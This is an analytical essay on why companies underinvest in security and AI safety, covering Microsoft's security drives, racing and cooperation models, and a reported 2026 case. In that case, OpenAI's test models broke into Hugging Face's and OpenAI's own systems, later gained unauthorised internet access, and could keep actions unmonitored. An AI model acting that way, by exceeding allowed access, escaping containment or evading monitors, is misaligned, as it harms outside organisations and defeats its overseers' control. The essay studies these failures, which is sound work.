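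Despite the initiative, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in July 2025 and compromised hundreds of systems. Microsoft had released patches earlier that month, but they were incomplete, and it had to issue new ones. The attacks hit servers that customers ran themselves, while much of the initiative concerned Microsoft's own cloud, so they don't prove that the initiative failed. They do show that Microsoft can make progress on its chosen measures while some of its customers remain vulnerable.

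Outside scrutiny weakened during the initiative. The US government dismissed the Review Board's members in January 2025, before they could check whether Microsoft had followed their recommendations.

### OpenAI's pauses and its move of engineers to security

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had also compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

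OpenAI employees had complained about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They said staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations.

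Most of the complaints in the report concerned spies and leaks. One was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. Limiting access rights helps against both foreign governments stealing secrets and AI agents escaping, so acting on the complaints might have reduced the damage, even though a warning about theft is not a prediction of an escape.

OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test or training run in which models used tools.

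#### What stopped and what resumed

OpenAI paused some work, but its *Pacing our model development* says the company did not stop all research, training or products. The main restrictions applied to reinforcement learning, a type of training that uses feedback to change how a model behaves.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Late July | After two weeks |
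| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Work on the new model Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | As each part met the rules |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | About 20 September | 1 October |

The two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. Their cost to OpenAI is unknown. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the attack used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, but their estimate excludes salaries and the cost of delaying new models.

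OpenAI also moved engineers to security. Reuters' source said that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the share and said the company had "put them to securing ourselves". The engineers used Astra to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and help repair them.

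Neither source gives the number of engineers moved or how long they stayed. If a quarter of the engineers moved for three months, that would be about 6% of a year's production engineering, compared with 25% if they moved for a year. Putting a product executive in charge probably made it easier to take people off product work, but it could also make it easier for him to move them back when a launch approaches.

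OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had also shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power an activity uses, so if the whole shift went to monitoring, it could cover activity that used between a quarter and a half of the company's computing power. Some of it may have gone to other safety work.

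#### Brockman's explanation

Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He was admitting that the company had made a forecasting mistake, which better information could have corrected. The admission does not show whether OpenAI would have spent more on protecting other companies if it had forecast the danger correctly.

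Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI, which had warned about cyber-capable models in February, had not secured itself earlier. Brockman replied that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a more secure test environment early in the year. He also argued that using AI to find weaknesses a few months earlier would have achieved much less because the models were less capable then.

Brockman's argument is reasonable for flaws that only a newer model could find. It is less convincing for access rights, network separation and monitoring, which do not require a very capable model. OpenAI changed all three within weeks of the incident, so at least some of this work could have been done earlier. A secure environment also helps only if the company uses it for dangerous tests.

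#### Better test results and another escape

By September, OpenAI had some evidence of improvement. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests, based on the July incident, in which a model could try to compromise surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

Finding no failures is encouraging, but it does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. If Astra misbehaved once in 1,000 similar situations, it would still have about a 90% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. OpenAI also designed the tests after studying one incident, and the next failure might look different.

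On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, another model under test gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that its network controls had a gap. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this suggested the August improvements were insufficient. Chen had attributed the earlier escapes to tests in May and June that used procedures OpenAI had since abandoned, but that could not explain an escape in September.

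OpenAI stopped using its most capable models internally while it closed the gap and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found more weaknesses, including ways to reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed them and had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting it. Training resumed on 1 October.

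Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

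Each search seems to have found weaknesses that earlier ones missed, partly because OpenAI was looking harder. The September escape is stronger evidence of a continuing problem because it happened after OpenAI had added controls to prevent one.

#### The position in November

Some of OpenAI's changes had become part of its normal operations by November. On 18 November, the company said it was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). It had also concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

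Other work seems to have come in bursts. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces a statement of 3 November in which OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint". OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, with a maximum of $172,000 including bonuses. The word "sprint" suggests that many of the engineers reassigned in August would not work on security permanently, although OpenAI has not said so.

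OpenAI also gave outsiders a larger role. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can see some internal material, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

This access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other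 employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Limits on conversations matter because employees may know about problems that nobody has written down, so an assessor who can inspect a model but cannot talk freely to the people who train it may miss the most useful place to look. Employees may also be more cautious since OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which the Associated Press reported.

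OpenAI made some of these changes partly under outside pressure. It said the assessments also supported commitments it had made under an agreement with the White House. In the same month, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims, but the suit gives OpenAI a financial reason it did not have in July to strengthen its safeguards.

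### Why failures succeed where warnings do not

Before each shift, people had pointed out weaknesses, but far fewer engineers worked on them than afterward. To act on a warning, managers have to give up a feature now to prevent a loss that may never happen. After a public failure, the loss is real, and customers and officials ask what the company will do. This makes it easier for a manager to delay a feature and harder to defend releasing it on time.

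Important warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight, so a manager's decision not to act on one is better judged by whether the work would have been worthwhile given what the company knew at the time. Replacing old keys and requiring a second proof of identity on test accounts would probably have been worthwhile, because both cost little compared with a serious intrusion. Preparing for an attack by hundreds of AI agents is harder to judge, since no company had experienced one.

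Other people suffered much of the harm, but the failures also threatened the companies themselves, so none of the cases shows a company moving thousands of engineers solely to protect strangers. Microsoft could lose customers after the worms, and the US government, a victim of the 2023 intrusion, was one of Microsoft's most important customers. Hugging Face had less power over OpenAI than these customers had over Microsoft, but the July incident also damaged OpenAI's own research systems and drew regulators' attention.

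### Whether the changes last

Temporarily moving engineers to fixing flaws works best when the backlog will not quickly return. Suppose a company has 1,000 unfixed flaws, finds 100 more each month, and can fix 80 a month with its usual staff. If extra engineers fix another 350 a month for three months, ten flaws remain. When those engineers go back to building features, the backlog grows by 20 a month and takes about four years to reach 1,000 again. But if AI doubles the number of flaws found to 200 a month, the backlog grows by 120 a month and reaches 1,000 in about eight months.

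The company can avoid this by keeping more people on repairs or reducing the number of new flaws. Microsoft's compiler protections and development rules kept working after its engineers returned to Windows features in 2002. Automatic key replacement is similar, because nobody has to choose security over a feature each time. OpenAI's monitoring also keeps running after engineers have built it, but the company has to keep paying for the computing, so managers could still be tempted to reduce the monitoring.

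Microsoft's experience suggests that a company can keep its security rules after it has stopped giving security the priority that led to them. Microsoft was still using its Security Development Lifecycle when the Review Board found that its security culture had become inadequate. The rules had been written for shipping software safely, and they did not ensure that the company would replace an old key in a cloud service. For changes to last, someone therefore has to notice when the company's main risks have changed.

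There is some evidence of a similar pattern among drug companies. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that serious errors made these companies focus more on safety, but that their attention later drifted back towards innovation. Drug companies differ from software companies in many ways, including much stricter rules about what they may sell, so we can't infer from this finding how quickly OpenAI's attention will drift.

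Many companies do not plan to spend more on security after a breach. In IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* survey, the share of breached organisations that planned to increase security spending fell from 63% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. Some of those not planning an increase may already have been spending enough, or may have decided to use their existing budget better. The survey does not measure actual spending.

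Accounting data cannot show whether companies made a lasting change in their security effort. Mutallimov and colleagues found that companies invested more after data breaches, but not necessarily in security, and they followed the companies for only a year. That is too short to show a lasting change, which would have to continue through several budgets and probably a change of managers.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. Timing may not fully explain the difference, because better-managed organisations may both invest earlier and have fewer breaches. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a rushed response makes up for earlier neglect.

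Microsoft and OpenAI are also a selected sample. They are large and closely watched, and they could move many engineers without going out of business. Suppose 100 companies have serious failures, and ten respond with a major reorganisation while the other 90 change little. If journalists and researchers write mostly about those ten, readers will think that failures usually lead to large changes.

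Serious breaches are rare, so a few years without one after a reorganisation are weak evidence that it worked. Comparing many companies that responded differently to similar breaches would give better evidence, especially if researchers could track their patching times and security staffing for five or ten years.

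## How competition affects an AI developer's safety budget

Competition can widen the gap between what an AI developer spends on safety and what would be best for everyone, because a developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. It can also narrow the gap if customers and recruits prefer the more careful company.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

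A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower can do one of two things:

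- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worth almost s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to cut its safety to win if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

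With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is only 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. The follower could then win with a safety level of 0.3, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. The follower never wins in either case, but the race is dangerous because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

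Adding more teams usually increases the danger, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, where a high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
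| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger also tends to increase when teams know more about their positions in the race, because a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Without that information, a team cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

Both findings have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams then take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than keeping them private if µ and e are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

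Nobody knows the real values of Δ, e or µ, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their own AI is, but OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had underestimated its models' hacking ability. Finally, the model assumes that every gain in safety reduces a team's competitive position by an equal amount, but some safety work improves a product, and a team would do that work even in a close race.

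Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that another assumption, that finishing first is worth a great deal, may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and may face clearer rules. AI development may also have no finish line, so a company that falls behind could try again. It would still have a reason to hurry, especially if it was only slightly behind.

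The model also leaves out laws and customers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, consider why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

A legal minimum for safety would change the result of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a leader that chooses complete safety loses only if the follower chooses a safety level below 0.8. If the law required every team to choose at least 0.85, the leader could choose complete safety without losing. But a regulator would have to be able to measure each team's safety level, s, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that even experts with inside access find this hard.

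### What a careful developer buys when it is in a hurry

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* models how a single developer chooses safety measures. These measures make an AI system less useful to the developer, for example by delaying it, and the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. One version of the model describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks as seriously as its critics do but has less time than it would like. It might believe, for instance, that letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous.

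Such a developer first buys the measures that remove the most risk for their cost. Suppose it can choose from three.

| Measure | Delay | Risk removed, in percentage points | Risk removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters | 4 days | 2 | 0.5 |
| More testing | 10 days | 3 | 0.3 |
| Retraining the model | 30 days | 6 | 0.2 |

Suppose also that each day of delay adds 0.25 points to the risk that a less careful rival gets ahead and causes a catastrophe. The developer adopts the filters and the testing, which remove 5 points of risk and add 3.5. It does not retrain the model, because that would remove 6 points and add 7.5.

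People who want the developer to be safer can try to make it willing to accept more delay, or they can find safety measures that take less time. If researchers found a way to retrain the model in 15 days, retraining would add only 3.75 points, and the developer would do it. Its total delay would rise from 14 days to 29, so a faster technique can lead a developer to spend more time on safety.

A more capable developer may also accept more delay for safety. If it were so far ahead that each day of delay added only 0.1 points of risk, it would adopt all three measures even with their original delays, because the measures would remove 11 points and the delay would add only 4.4. Redwood Research argues more generally that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a developer that becomes more powerful in any way will give up more for safety.

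In the racing model, an advance by the leader increases its lead, Δ, and allows more safety, but the same advance by the follower reduces Δ and forces the leader to take more risk. The model is therefore a weak argument for capability research in general. Redwood Research also notes that advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking, so a leader may not keep its advantage for long.

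The trade-off also works differently when a developer does not share its critics' concerns and acts under pressure. Employees who understand the risks and can threaten to leave may still negotiate for the measures that remove the most risk. Regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may ask for something else, and the developer will do whatever satisfies them with the least effort. If a regulator asked only for test reports, the developer in the example might run more tests even after retraining had become the better use of its time. Redwood Research thinks these cases may well matter more than the efficient ones.

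### Whether outside work replaces a company's own

Charities and governments also pay for AI safety research. In 2026, some advocates of more safety research argued that much of this money achieves less than it seems to, because commercial demand determines how much safety work a company wants. If outsiders do work the company would have paid for, the company can do less itself.

Suppose the first unit of safety work is worth about $200,000 to a company and each further unit is worth $1,000 less. If a unit costs $100,000, the company pays for 100 units. A charity then provides 20 units of the same work for free. The company then pays for only 80, so the total is still 100, and the charity has in effect given the company $2 million.

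Replacement is only partial if the company's costs rise as it does more, perhaps because skilled researchers are scarce. Suppose each unit costs the company $1,000 more than the last and the hundredth costs $100,000. The company again does 100 units on its own. If the charity provides 20 units, the company cuts its own work to 90. That cut offsets half of the charity's contribution, so the total rises to 110.

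The argument depends on outsiders doing the same kind of work that the company would have done. A company has little commercial reason to pay for research on verifying an international treaty, or for a speculative approach to alignment that may take ten years, so outsiders who fund such research replace very little of the company's own spending. Even similar work may differ in quality. A company that wants its model to pass a safety test may train away the visible problem, while a researcher who worries about catastrophe may look for its cause.

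Redwood Research's model suggests a stronger reply. Outside research often produces a more efficient method instead of a finished piece of work, and in the earlier example such a method doubled the delay the developer was willing to accept. Outside work can also uncover problems that the company then has to fix, as when METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026.

Nobody seems to have measured how much replacement happens. It is probably greatest for work that makes current products behave better, because customers already pay for that, and small for work on dangers that would mostly harm other people. Some companies may fund safety partly because their leaders care about it, and these companies could spend what they save on other safety work.

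The same people also argued that visible failures make companies, governments and the public take AI risks more seriously, so work that prevents small failures may weaken the pressure for stronger precautions. The attack on Hugging Face did have this effect on some people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons why he now wanted slower progress: the attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors.

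But failures do not reliably make a company safer. OpenAI's models escaped again in September, when awareness of the danger was already high. Waiting for warnings also works only while AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the people who made the argument admitted they did not know how long that would last.

### Safety as a selling point

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

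Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI while encouraging them to be safer. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

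In at least one clear case, an AI developer copied a rival's safety promise. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has fully kept the promise. Competition immediately affected what OpenAI promised, but had less effect on what evaluators could do.

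Some of the companies' employees think competition is bad for safety overall. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing and that safety was falling behind, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. These people have seen the work from inside, but they cannot observe how much safety work the companies would do without rivals. A monopolist might have more time for safety, or it might do less because it had less need to impress recruits and customers.

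Mowshowitz has suggested that developers underinvest in safety partly by mistake. He thinks all the leading developers invest far too little in alignment and safety even for their own good, and that they would sell more if they shifted resources to this work. If he is right, a developer could do more safety work without waiting for its rivals.

### When rivals can cooperate

Developers may all prefer to be more careful, but each may be afraid to go first. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma. The following table shows how much each outcome might be worth to one of two companies.

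| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 2 |
| Company hurries | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets 2 more by hurrying than by being careful. The same is true for the rival, so both hurry and each gets 4, although each would have got 8 if both had been careful.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

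- The companies gain more when both are careful (the 8 is higher).
- A company loses less by being careful alone (the 2 is higher).
- A company gains less by hurrying while its rival is careful (the 10 is lower).
- Both companies lose more when everyone hurries (the 4 is lower).

The fifth condition is trust. It makes no difference with the payoffs in the table, because even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by hurrying. But if fines or lost customers reduced the gain from hurrying against a careful rival from 10 to 7, being careful would be the better choice for a company that thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance its rival will be careful too. A rule too weak to force companies to be careful can still make it worthwhile for them to trust each other.

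Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to meet safety standards. They also want to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, since a company that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless may become reckless itself. Their argument is based on economic theory and includes no measurements of AI companies. They deliberately examine pessimistic cases, in which companies care only about profit and being first is a real advantage.

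### What OpenAI and Anthropic signed

In 2026, leaders of both companies called for slower development, but none of their joint documents commits the companies to slowing down. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) combined separate events when it described a call for a slowdown signed by both companies.

| Date | Statement | Who supported it | What it asked for or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | More than 1,200 employees signed, and both companies endorsed it | US support for developing ways to slow AI progress if necessary |
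| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Altman and other rivals agreed in public | A slower pace, with outside evaluators as the only firm commitment |
| 29 September | White House accord | Executives of six companies signed | Voluntary controls, audits and regular meetings |
| 30 November | Separate essays from Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company supported its own | Limits set by law (Anthropic) or by shared industry standards (OpenAI) |

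The July letter asked for preparation and did not call for an immediate change of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The shares were higher among the best-known people, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

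After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go, or whether antitrust enforcers would allow them to coordinate. Antitrust law exists partly because agreements between rivals can hurt customers, and an agreement to slow the release of better products could hurt customers even if it also made the products safer. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help.

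Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". The accord that Trump presented two weeks later asks companies to monitor their models, have internal and external reviewers check the controls, and make a board committee responsible for them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

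The companies have some of the conditions for cooperation. Brockman attributed their coordination to old personal relationships, which may help them trust each other. They also share a fear of the worst outcome. But OpenAI complained in November that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

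OpenAI proposes that developers agree on capability levels that no model may exceed without sufficient safeguards. It would define these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own results. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

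The racing model also suggests that publishing capability scores usually makes a race riskier, because each company can see how close its rivals are. But secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues recognise. Publication is therefore safest when it comes with an enforceable limit. Without one, a company that learned its lead was small might hurry.

### Slowing down alone

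Both companies have also slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after serious incidents, so the pauses show how a company responds to failure as much as to competition. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until 2027, citing safety.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. In November, the company postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

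Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If "dozens" means about 50, the total is at least 150 people, or roughly 3% of the company's staff in September. That is more than the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic earlier in the year, although some of the new work is security and compliance. Anthropic has not said how long the moves will last.

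This decision is hard to explain with a strict version of the racing model, in which any delay lets a close rival win. Anthropic may have had a large enough lead to wait six weeks, as Redwood Research's model would suggest, or it may have expected the delay to help it with recruits, customers and regulators. It may also have cared about reducing the risk for its own sake. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered.

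Anthropic is doing less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. The law proposed by its CEO, Dario Amodei, would require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. A company in a collective action problem would behave this way, accepting a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals had to accept it too.

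## Whether security practice predicts investment in AI safety

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident to force it, which is one reason to hope that AI developers will invest enough in safety. But the industry is young and offers few such cases. People who are less hopeful point to the much longer record of software security. Their argument has four steps:

1. Software companies leave security work undone even when they know how to do it and can afford it.
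2. They do this because much of the harm falls on other people, because nobody sees the breaches that good work prevents, and because companies are in a hurry to release products.
3. The same causes act on AI safety at least as strongly.
4. AI developers will therefore invest less in safety than the risk warrants, unless something changes their incentives.

The fullest version of this argument is *Security Mindset* (2022), by elspood, a pseudonymous security professional with more than 20 years' experience attacking and defending computer systems. In it, elspood reports that the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation produced was how strongly its leaders rewarded security. Many leaders had little reason to do so, because a breach often harms customers more than the company. One example is the retailer TJX, which had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions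 of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. AI developers face a much harder problem, and elspood expects no better from them.

Jen Easterly made a similar comparison as director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CIO Dive, she said the technology industry had put speed to market ahead of security, and warned against "making some of the mistakes with artificial intelligence" that it had made with other technology. In a speech that CISA published, she said that consumers and small organisations bear most of the burden of insecure products, and that few chief information security officers have the influence to make their companies choose safer products.

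### Neglect or sensible priorities

Even people who think most software is dangerously insecure accept that some security work is not worth doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote two fictional dialogues in which a security expert called Coral criticises how companies build software. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral concedes that if a product stays offline, has few users, handles no money or valuable data, and cannot injure anyone, it is probably best to fix bugs as they appear.

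A reader who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy asked in the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* whether lax security was a mistake. Thieves probably have most people's card details, but the reader had hardly ever heard of anyone losing more than $1,000, and banks can refund the money. Fraud is a tiny fraction of a typical company's costs, so the company takes some precautions, but not the elaborate ones that experts want.

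Another reader replied that small losses might unexpectedly grow. Suppose a bank loses $20 million a year to fraud and could halve its losses by spending $30 million a year. That would be wasteful, because it would save only $10 million. But if there is also a 3% chance each year that fraud rises a hundredfold to $2 billion, the same precautions save about $40 million a year on average, and a bank that looked only at past losses would wrongly reject them.

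Companies have also improved security a good deal. In 2024, Jeffrey Ladish asked his audience who had noticed malicious software on their devices in the past year. Very few raised their hands, and he thought half would have done so in 2000. A show of hands is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the fall in serious Windows flaws after Microsoft's halt in 2002. Ladish added that attackers had kept up, so the most capable states could still break into almost any target if they would pay enough. Companies seem to have made the most progress on the problems their customers could see.

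Low spending is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect security, but they do sometimes skip work that would have taken little effort and clearly been worthwhile, as when Microsoft failed to retire an old login key. AI developers can't use Coral's concession as an excuse, because their models are online, have many users, handle valuable data and could injure people.

### Incentives and misunderstandings

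If weak incentives cause the neglect, stronger ones should reduce it, and some evidence suggests they do. One of elspood's employers threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security flaw report without fixing the flaw. Bonuses for having few flaws and fixing them quickly also helped.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out that the payments company PayPal did not expect fraud to be a problem when it started, but succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. Fraud cost PayPal its own money, so the example fits the view that companies mainly neglect harm to others. It also shows that a company can sometimes learn security after launching its product.

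Incentives do not explain everything, however. For several years, elspood tested the same organisation's website and found the same flaw, which let an attacker run code in other people's browsers. Each year the organisation wrote a more complicated filter to block the attacks in the previous report. It never made the lasting fix, which was to convert users' text into a harmless form before displaying it. The organisation was doing security work, but its engineers had misunderstood the problem, so a larger budget might not have helped.

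### Reasons to expect more investment than in security

Customers can judge a model's everyday behaviour much better than they can judge a program's security. A business that buys an AI agent soon notices if it ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so developers can charge more for a model that behaves well. One commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* says that much of the safety work on current models consists of writing a long specification of how a model should behave, for example when a user asks for medical advice or for help with a biological weapon. Some of this work would pay for itself even if nobody at the company worried about catastrophe. But customers reward only the behaviour they see, and few will ever see how a model acts when it has a chance to escape.

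Many people at AI companies also care about AI's dangers apart from any effect on business, as the employees' letter in July 2026 suggests, whereas few people join a retailer because they worry about data breaches. AI staff with these concerns can change how much their company spends on safety if they hold senior posts or are hard to replace. But their concern is a less dependable incentive than revenue, because a company that falls behind may no longer be able to afford the safety work its staff want.

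A catastrophe would probably destroy the company that caused it, whereas TJX survived its breach. This gives a developer a strong reason to invest, but the company can lose only what it is worth. Consider a developer worth $1 trillion with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would also cost other people $100 trillion. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, while everyone's together is $1.01 trillion, or 101 times as much. In the formula from the earlier worked example, the best amount to spend grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so the social optimum would be about ten times the private one. The developer could spend far more than any ordinary company spends on security and still spend only a tenth of what would be best. (The calculation leaves out the value that its managers place on their own lives, which a large enough catastrophe would also threaten.)

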